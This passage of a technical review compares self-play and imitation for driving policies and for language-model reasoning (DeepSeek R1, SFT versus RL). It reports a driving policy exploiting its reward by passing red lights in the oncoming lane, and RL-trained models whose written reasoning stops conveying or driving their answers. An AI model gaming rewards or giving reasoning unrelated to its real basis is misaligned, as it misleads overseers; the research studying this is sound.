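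In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the camera policy scored 0.490, compared with 0.520 for the self-play policy used to train it and 0.452 for the best system trained on human driving. Its lead over the human-trained system is small, and Xiong and colleagues had to use their own versions of two of the benchmark's component measures. In the most extreme scenes, where other cars may actively drive into the tested one, the human-trained system did better, scoring 0.255 to the camera policy's 0.150. Xiong and colleagues say that their policy responds so cautiously in these scenes that it often fails to complete its route.

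### Policies that rely on others to give way

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried GIGAFLOW's approach on a smaller scale. They trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the one they studied most closely had 57 years of driving experience. It collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes and scored 29 on a benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93.

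Some of the failures came from the reward, which penalized a car for crossing a stop line on red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others came from a mismatch between the training rule and the benchmark's rule for cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed. Human recordings would discourage driving around the line, since people hardly ever do it, but so would the penalty that Sisask and colleagues suggest for driving through the junction on red.

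A policy that learns only from its copies can avoid collisions without reliably following right-of-way rules. In another test, the researchers set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one situation.

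The copies had evidently found a dependable way to decide who goes first, but it was unrelated to legal priority. It could easily fail with a human driver on the main road who expects the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. They also note that one of GIGAFLOW's most striking results, an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a self-play test.

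The policy learned only some of the other traffic rules. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, but it stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing only 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them 15% of the time. The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues propose adding more reward terms or, for rules that are hard to write down, combining self-play with human data.

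### Changing the traffic around the policy

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured how much self-play policies depend on familiar traffic. In their test suite, BehaviorBench, the tested policy drives one car, and the researchers can change what controls the others. The score for a scene is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort, alignment with the lane and distance from the lane's centre.

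The table gives average scores out of 100 on 1,000 scenes chosen because they are hard and interactive. The self-play policy had a simple reward for reaching its destination without colliding or leaving the road. SMART is a small version of the imitation model described earlier, trained by behaviour cloning. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are all one self-play policy, trained with random reward weights as in GIGAFLOW.

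| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59 | 34 |
| SMART | 47 | 37 |
| Aggressive drivers | 46 | 24 |
| Rule-based cars | 45 | 28 |
| Normal drivers | 43 | 19 |
| Mixture of the three styles | 43 | 15 |
| Cautious drivers | 40 | 10 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37 | 38 |

The self-play policy scored 59 among copies of itself and 37 to 47 in other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but some of it arises because the copies are easier to drive among. When copies of the self-play policy replaced rule-based traffic, SMART and two rule-based planners each gained 5 or 6 points. The self-play policy gained 14, so familiarity with its own copies probably accounts for only about 9 of those points.

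Even in unfamiliar traffic, the self-play policy beat SMART except among replayed humans, where the two scored about the same. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, it beat SMART with all eight kinds of traffic. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SMART because the score requires reaching a destination that SMART isn't given. SMART uses the road layout and past movements to predict how traffic will continue.

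Over 100 billion steps of training, the self-play policy's at-fault collision rate stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself. In rule-based traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve with more training. A more complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane alignment, widened the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's randomized reward weights an effective remedy, but one that needs an enormous amount of training and a carefully chosen range for each weight.

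A richer reward made driving look more human. On the random scenes, the policy with the simple reward had a Waymo realism score of 0.64. The three driving styles, which had a richer reward with random weights, scored 0.68 to 0.70, and SMART, an imitation model, scored 0.74. The richer reward, a list of written preferences, therefore closed about half of the gap to SMART without any human demonstrations.

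Hand-written rules also improved performance. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that follows a rule-based planner whenever the planner finds an acceptable path. Otherwise, it simulates each of the self-play policy's preferred actions for one second and chooses among them. On the hard scenes with replayed human traffic, the hybrid scored 52, compared with 37 for self-play alone. This favours the narrowing explanation, although the score directly rewards the smooth, lane-following style that the planner provides.

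### Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, took the opposite approach. They used a sparse reward for reaching the destination and relied on a KL penalty to supply the rest. Their anchor policy was cloned from 200 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. The loss is

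L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · D(τ‖π)

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, τ is the anchor and π is the policy in training. They set λ to 0.06 for the policy they examined most closely.

They trained policies with and without the anchor, both in self-play and among replayed human drivers. The table shows how each policy did when driving one car among replayed humans in 10,000 new scenes.

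| Traffic in training | Anchor | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | No | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Copies of itself | Yes | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Replayed humans | No | 71.7% | 19.5% | 10.3% |
| Replayed humans | Yes | 72.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

The anchor cut the collision rate by 46% for the policy trained in self-play and by 42% for the policy trained among replayed human drivers. If it helped mainly by preparing the policy for human conventions, the reduction should have been much smaller with human traffic, so much of the benefit seems to come from changing how the car itself drives. The cloned anchor had the same collision rate as the anchored self-play policy, about 14%, but reached its destination in only 44% of scenes.

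Anchored policies drove more like people. In the training scenes, anchoring reduced the average deviation from the recorded paths by about 60% and the average speed error by almost two thirds. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the anchored policy had fewer collisions because its driving style matched the recorded traffic better and it kept further from other cars.

However, road departures rose by about two percentage points, whichever traffic the policy had trained in. Errors in the demonstrations are a likely reason. The researchers had to estimate the drivers' actions from their recorded positions, and replaying these actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. The trained policies also left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger.

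*TerraZero* (2026), which describes the simulator that Xiong and colleagues used, argues that this kind of penalty ties behaviour to the recorded demonstrations and stops self-play from exploring freely beyond them. The constraint is evidently loose, since the anchored policy reached its destination far more often than its anchor did. But the extra road departures suggest that the policy still picked up some of the anchor's faults.

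### A stronger model of human driving

A policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving is a crude model of human drivers, so a better model might make a better anchor. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a large imitation model of the same type as SMART. The imitation model observes the whole scene, while each car's policy observes only its surroundings and has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

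Unlike Cornelisse and Vinitsky, they put the policy first in the KL divergence. They also tried a separate reward for choosing actions that the imitation model considers likely. The two are closely related:

D(π‖τ) = −H(π) − Σ π(a) · ln τ(a)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. Rewarding likely actions reduces only the second part, so it pushes the policy towards always choosing the most common human action. Penalizing the full divergence also rewards variety. In one set of experiments, self-play with only the task reward had a realism score of 0.70. Adding a reward for likely actions to the reward for reaching the destination gave 0.69, whereas adding the KL penalty gave 0.73.

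The table compares the main methods on the Waymo benchmark. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded path in the closest of 32 attempts.

| Method | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play, small cloned anchor | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| Self-play, large anchor (SPACeR) | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K, a fine-tuned version of SMART | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

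The large anchor was much better than the small one, which barely helped. The large anchor did not have to drive well to help. Chang and colleagues also used a weaker imitation model that scored only 0.64 on its own, below self-play without an anchor, yet the policy anchored to it reached 0.73. A model can give sensible probabilities for the next action and still drive unrealistically over a whole scene, because its errors compound. Self-play can use those probabilities and correct the errors through practice.

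Chang and colleagues also found that an anchored policy did not need the reward for reaching its destination, and that removing this reward slightly raised realism. They point out that the reward encourages cars to accelerate unnaturally to arrive as soon as possible, so the anchor may help partly by counteracting a fault in the reward.

### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the small cloned anchor in 2026, with far more training. They call the method spiced self-play, because a little human data flavours a policy that learns mostly from simulation. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

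L = L_policy + c_v · L_value − c_H · H + (λ/M) · Σ D( τ(·|o_j) ‖ π(·|o_j) )

The first term makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The second trains the network to predict future reward, and the third encourages variety. The last term averages the KL divergence over M situations o_j that the policy itself has reached, with λ fixed at 0.075. The penalty therefore applies even in situations that no human driver in the recordings encountered.

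The divergence runs from the anchor to the policy, the reverse of the order used for Diplomacy, so the exponential formula does not apply. If Q(a) is the value of an action, the best compromise between value and penalty is instead

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (c − Q(a))

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that an action worse than the best one by an amount g keeps at least λ/(λ + g) of its anchor probability. For λ = 0.075 and g = 1, that is 7%. If the anchor steers off the road with probability 0.05, and doing so is worse than the best action by 1, the policy will still do so with a probability of at least 0.0035. A costlier mistake lowers this minimum but never brings it to zero. Actual training scales the values differently and includes other terms, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show how this penalty can preserve human errors as well as human habits.

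Adding an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human data made self-play more realistic and cut at-fault collisions among replayed human drivers from 2.1% to 0.7%. SMART, trained on 52 days of data, was more realistic still but caused more than twice as many collisions. When trained on only 30 minutes, SMART caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. The anchor alone also drove poorly, with a task score of 0.37 compared with 0.97 for the policy trained with it, so most of that policy's competence came from self-play.

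The anchored policy's collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity, a common predictor of injury.

| | No anchor | 30-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Mean change in velocity | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Largest change in velocity | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Share above 1 mph | 94.2% | 96.1% |
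| Share above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Share above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The average collision was only slightly milder, but severe ones almost disappeared. The size of this effect is uncertain because the percentages do not match the collision counts. The anchored policy's percentages fit 51 collisions rather than 62, which would make the 2.0% a single collision.

The anchored policies collided less but left the road more often, which may be why the task score hardly changed. With only 10 minutes of human data, however, the total collision rate, which includes collisions that other cars caused, was higher than with no human data.

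### Human habits or slower driving

The anchored policy took an average of 64 steps (6.4 seconds) to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the policy without an anchor. A slower car has more time to avoid a collision and hits less hard if it does collide. Part of the gain in safety may therefore come from lower speed, which does not require human data.

The reward itself encourages speed. The training algorithm discounts future reward by 1% per step, so reaching the destination after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, while reaching it after 64 steps, the anchored policy's pace, is worth 0.53, or 23% less. The reward has no terms for keeping a distance, braking gently or obeying a speed limit. Cornelisse and colleagues left such terms out deliberately, to see whether human-compatible driving could emerge from the anchor, but they therefore compared the anchor with an unusually bare reward.

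In the videos, the anchored policy also followed other cars at a greater distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. It kept closer to the human path, with an average sideways error of 1.3 metres, compared with 2.4 for the faster policy. But even this difference may be partly due to speed, because the faster policy's error came mostly from swerving around replayed cars.

In BehaviorBench, a richer reward raised realism by 0.04 to 0.06, about as much as the 0.045 that Cornelisse and colleagues gained from the anchor. The scenes and training methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preferences written into the reward can improve this measure of human-likeness about as much as a small amount of human data. The richer reward did less for robustness, leaving the policy just as dependent on familiar traffic, whereas the anchor reduced collisions with traffic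 the policy had not seen in training.

Testing two more policies would help separate these effects. One would be trained by self-play with a speed limit or a weaker discount but no anchor, and the other by self-play anchored to a slow, careful machine driver. If either had as few collisions as the policy with the human anchor, the benefit would come from restraint rather than from anything specifically human.

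### More maps or more human data

Cornelisse and colleagues also varied the number of recorded scenes used for self-play. Each scene supplied a map and the cars' starting points and destinations, but not the routes people drove. They combined different numbers of scenes with different amounts of human data for the anchor, then tested the policies on 200 especially interactive scenes. They ran each test scene ten times, both with replayed humans and with rule-based cars that react to others.

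| Maps | Human data | Task score, replayed humans | At-fault collisions, replayed humans | At-fault collisions, rule-based cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.31 | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.43 | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| 100 | None | 0.60 | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.72 | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.87 | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 0.90 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | None | 0.89 | 4.1% | 3.2% |
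| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 0.93 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | None | 0.91 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 50,000 | 30 minutes | 0.93 | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 50,000 raised the score without an anchor from 0.31 to 0.91. The anchor added 0.11 with 10 maps but only 0.02 with 50,000. Varied practice therefore improved competence much more than human data did, and it provided some of the same benefit. Similarly, in *Overcooked*, a wider range of starting situations made agents more robust than copying people did.

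With 50,000 maps, the anchor still prevented almost half of the at-fault collisions with replayed humans, even though their rate was already low. On these hard scenes, 10 minutes of human data also reduced total collisions from 8.7% to 6.9%, unlike in the larger test.

More human data did not reliably help. With 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps, policies with a 30-minute anchor scored higher than those with a three-hour anchor. Policies with the 30-hour anchor clearly scored highest only with 50,000 maps, reaching 0.95. The realism score did not improve beyond 30 minutes of data either. The 30-hour anchor drove far better than the 30-minute one, so if anchors helped mainly by supplying good driving strategies, better anchors should have produced better policies. The results fit the narrowing explanation better, because even a rough idea of what people do may rule out most strange ways of driving.

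Human driving also contributed more than the figure of 30 minutes suggests. The 50,000 maps come from 125 hours of recorded traffic, which supplied realistic starting positions and destinations for every car. GIGAFLOW and TerraTransfer set starting positions and destinations without such recordings.

SMART had a lower task score on the hard scenes, 0.43, but its at-fault collision rate was 2.7%, almost the same as the 2.6% for spiced self-play with 30 minutes of data. Spiced self-play thus lost the clear safety advantage it had over this imitation model in ordinary scenes, though SMART may have avoided some collisions by making less progress.

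### Traffic that cannot react

Replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car repeats the original driver's movements exactly, it will never hit anyone, because the original driver didn't. Cornelisse and colleagues confirmed this by replaying the recorded actions without rounding, which produced no collisions. But if the car arrives two seconds earlier than the original driver did, the replayed drivers still move as they did around the original driver, and none of them will brake for it. A test with replayed humans therefore directly rewards human timing, even where different timing would be just as safe on a real road.

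With ten or 100 maps, the anchor prevented nearly as many at-fault collisions among rule-based cars as among replayed humans. With 10,000 maps, it gave no advantage among rule-based cars. With 50,000, it reduced the collision rate by 2.3 percentage points among replayed humans but only 1.0 among rule-based cars, a difference that could be due to chance. For policies that already drive well, much of the measured benefit may depend on replayed traffic that can't respond.

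But rule-based cars are also a poor substitute for people, because they have few of the habits that a human anchor might teach a policy to expect. An anchor could help a policy deal with real drivers at a junction but make no difference with these cars. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the policies in virtual reality, so that the other drivers would be both human and able to react.

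## Worked examples before reinforcement learning in language models

In driving, half an hour of human data changed a policy's driving style more than its ability to drive. A similar question arises about reasoning in language models. A model trained by reward can learn to solve hard mathematics problems, but its working may be difficult to follow. Developers often train models on worked solutions before training them by reward.

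A language model is a policy in the same sense as before. It observes the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A demonstration is a problem with a written solution, usually some reasoning followed by a final answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to give each token of the solution a high probability. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss for a problem x and a solution y as

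L = −Σ ln π( y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1) ), summed over the tokens of y.

This is behaviour cloning, so errors can compound once the model has to continue its own text.

Reinforcement learning needs only a problem and a way to check the answer. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards:

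A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and A_i is its advantage. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as a robot hand that never picks up the hammer learns nothing about using it.

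The parallel with robots is imperfect because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reward training begins. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model for its R1 series on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that this text included a significant volume of written-out reasoning. A "reward-only" model therefore skips SFT but still starts as a broad clone of human writing. SFT adds a second, narrower round of cloning, like the extra round that helped the *Minecraft* agent.

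Developers commonly generate the worked examples with a stronger model, or with the same model after earlier training, and keep the ones with correct answers. If supervised fine-tuning on these examples helps, that isn't evidence that human demonstrations were necessary, although people may have chosen or edited the examples.

### Reasoning that mixes languages

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The company suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration, partly because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required places. A weak KL penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest policy every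 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the model could drift far from its starting point.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. The reward did not discourage this switching, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's training text being mostly in those two languages.

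DeepSeek began training its next model, R1, with a small SFT stage intended to make the reasoning pleasant to read. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more, using their versions as a guide. People then checked the results. The final set contained thousands of examples.

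R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second SFT stage with about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. The table shows scores on AIME, CNMO (a Chinese mathematics olympiad), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IF-Eval (instruction following) and AlpacaEval (general responses compared by a language model judge).

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after small SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
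|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 started again from the base model, so when it scored 59.0% on AIME it had none of the reinforcement learning that had brought R1-Zero to 77.9%. DeepSeek describes the drop as a partial loss of reasoning ability caused by the small size of the dataset. It is more striking that a few thousand of R1-Zero's rewritten solutions passed on so much of its ability, since the base model had scored only 15.6%.

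The final R1 is much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and general writing, but it scores 9 points lower on CNMO and 4 points lower on GPQA. SFT may have reduced its reasoning ability, as DeepSeek originally worried. However, the two models' reinforcement learning also differed. R1-Zero could write responses of up to 65,536 tokens late in training, twice the limit in R1's first stage, and R1 had an extra reward for keeping to one language.

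The language consistency reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so a solution with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns 0.9 if the target is English. DeepSeek tested its effect on a smaller model trained on the same initial examples as R1. The model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning without the reward, but its consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left performance on mathematics about the same and slightly reduced performance on coding.

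Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, credit the initial SFT stage with fixing R1-Zero's language mixing. The smaller model's results suggest otherwise, because it learned a readable style from the examples and then gradually lost it during reinforcement learning. An explicit constraint preserved the style without further demonstrations, though it slightly reduced performance. The narrowing explanation fits this aspect of naturalness well.

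DeepSeek also notes that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". Users find the first-person style more engaging, but DeepSeek warns that it may lead them to trust the model more than is warranted, because the style reflects the developers' choices rather than human-like intelligence.

### Whether a reader can follow the reasoning

Keeping to one language makes reasoning easier to read but doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people or a strong language model whether the reasoning is clear. But a strong judge can fill in missing steps that a weaker reader couldn't, so reasoning that seems coherent line by line may still leave out a crucial step.

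*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a more practical test. It cuts off a model's reasoning before the answer, hides the original problem, and asks another model to predict where the reasoning is heading. A pleasant style helps the second model only if the text also conveys the steps.

Reinforcement learning can remove such steps even when a model keeps improving. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on number puzzles. At first it explained its checks in words, writing for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it listed one attempt after another, with the arithmetic but no commentary, until it found a solution.

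Reasoning can also be readable without influencing the answer, if the model has effectively settled on one before it starts writing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure these two properties separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short after each token and record the probability p_k that the model gives its eventual answer at that point. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

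importance = (1/T) Σ JS( p_k , p_T ), summed over the T tokens

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, each treated as the chance of a yes-or-no event. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it starts and stays that way, the score is zero. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through, the score is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

Sufficiency is measured by removing the stated answer from the reasoning and asking a second model to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the second model may guess the answer from incomplete reasoning, but a low average score clearly indicates that the reasoning conveys little.

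The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, using a reward for correct answers and no supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

On many of the other tasks, the model apparently didn't need to reason in writing. The researchers trained new copies to answer without reasoning first. Where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than those that reasoned first. Where either score was high, the copies that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. Rewarding only the answer puts no pressure on the model to write useful reasoning when it can succeed without it.

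A few worked examples changed this considerably. The researchers chose eight tasks where both measures were near zero and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model on the explanations without the final answers, then applied reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
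|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The demonstrations, none of which came from a person, made the model better at the tasks and its reasoning clearer and more relevant to the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without examples, by adding either the importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed at the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. To check that the model wasn't just repeating the question, they removed paraphrases of it from the reasoning, and sufficiency still improved.

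The extra reward improved the reasoning without any demonstrations, which supports the narrowing explanation for readability. But it gave the model no new information about how to solve a task, and it did not reliably raise accuracy where the model started near zero. Worked examples could provide that information and reliably raise accuracy in those cases.

### The claim that SFT memorizes

For a language model, robustness includes coping with rules, images or tasks that training did not cover. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that imitation and reinforcement learning have opposite effects on this robustness. They used two tasks, each in text-only and image versions.

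In the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the rule each time. To test visual changes separately, the researchers trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on New York and tested it on other cities.

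All the models started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, already trained with some SFT. The researchers then trained them further with either reinforcement learning or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives percentage scores under the changed conditions.

| Changed condition | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
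| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation by text, new rule | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation by images, new rule | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards in the other colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation in new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them all. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is especially large, but in that test a model can fail completely just by keeping a learned habit. If it has learned to answer "north" whatever the prompt says, it will fail every turn once the rules require "left", even if it understands the route.

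Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on letting the model revise its answer several times after feedback from a checking program. On the text card game, with the same computing budget, allowing ten attempts improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points, while allowing only one improved it by 0.5.

The study also doesn't show that worked examples are bad preparation for reinforcement learning. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT in the text card game, every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. But after too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the new rule.

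### Difficulty, quantity and source of the examples

Later studies suggest that much of SFT's poor generalization came from the examples researchers used. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, focus on the difficulty of those examples. In GRPO, a problem has no effect if the sampled responses are all right or all wrong, so the model learns only from problems it can sometimes solve. SFT has no such filter, so it pushes the model towards the given answer even when the model cannot solve the problem itself.

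The researchers worked with models that process both images and text. They had each model attempt every training example eight times, and called an example easy if all eight responses were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then trained on equal numbers of each kind. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had to name objects in photographs, training on hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic pictures of the objects by 14.1. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and 1.4 on artistic pictures.

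Removing the hard examples, which made up 13.5% of the full set, raised the model's average accuracy on four unfamiliar tests from 57.6% to 62.1%, compared with 59.5% for reinforcement learning on the full set. One likely reason is that hard examples produced larger changes to the network at each step, so a small number of them could dominate training.

SFT on medium examples beat reinforcement learning less consistently when the researchers updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% on the artistic pictures after SFT on medium examples, 35.0% after ordinary SFT, and 50.6% after reinforcement learning. Example difficulty therefore explains much of the gap between ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning in this case, but not all of it.

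Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons also usually give SFT only one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning may sample eight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, whether the solutions came from a larger model or from the model already trained with reinforcement learning.

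The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset in stages. With about 39,000 solutions, matching the number of correct solutions sampled during reinforcement learning, SFT performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the unfamiliar tasks. It performed equally well after they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers to match the total number sampled. SFT outperformed reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from the larger model.

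Hou and colleagues suggest that copying wrong answers helped because many of these solutions still contained correct steps. The larger datasets also covered more of the rare methods among the 138 the researchers identified, and models trained on these datasets used rare methods more often on unfamiliar tasks. This resembles the driving and *Overcooked* results, in which a wider range of practice made policies more robust.

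The study shows that a model can generalize well by imitation, but not that imitation makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. Most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. SFT passed on what that model had learned, as it did when DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's solutions to train R1.

Some of the measured differences may reflect the format of the answers rather than the quality of the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%, while the model trained on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't find a valid answer in most of that model's responses.

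The better source of examples varied between studies. Hou and colleagues got better generalization from the reinforcement-trained model's solutions than from the larger model's. Lu and colleagues found that a model did slightly better on visual mathematics and science problems with a large teacher's solutions (53.9% on average) than with its own correct ones (53.2%). Their model had not been through reinforcement learning, so it had less to learn from its own solutions.

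### Abilities that SFT protects or erodes

Training on one task can also worsen a model's performance on others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied this with language model agents, which act in a simulated environment over many steps. The environments were an online shop, a set of household tasks, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

The researchers compared two starting versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One had a short period of reinforcement learning in the shop. The other was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert demonstrations from the laboratory, mixed with the model's own attempts at the shop and household tasks. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the others. The table shows success rates before and after this training, except for one combination for which the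 study contains two conflicting sets of figures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test task in SFT data | Without SFT | With SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Shop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | Household | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| Shop | Household | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Shop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| Household | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

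After Sokoban training, the version without SFT lost more than half of its success in the shop, while the version with SFT lost about a tenth. The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which was not in the SFT data. There, the version without SFT held steady or improved slightly, while the version with SFT lost about a third of its success.

The protection looks more reliable than the harm. SFT reduced the losses in all three comparisons where it covered the test task. The evidence of erosion comes from a single environment that SFT did not cover, where success was already low, so a fall of a third was only four or five percentage points. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that robustness gained in one area will extend to others.

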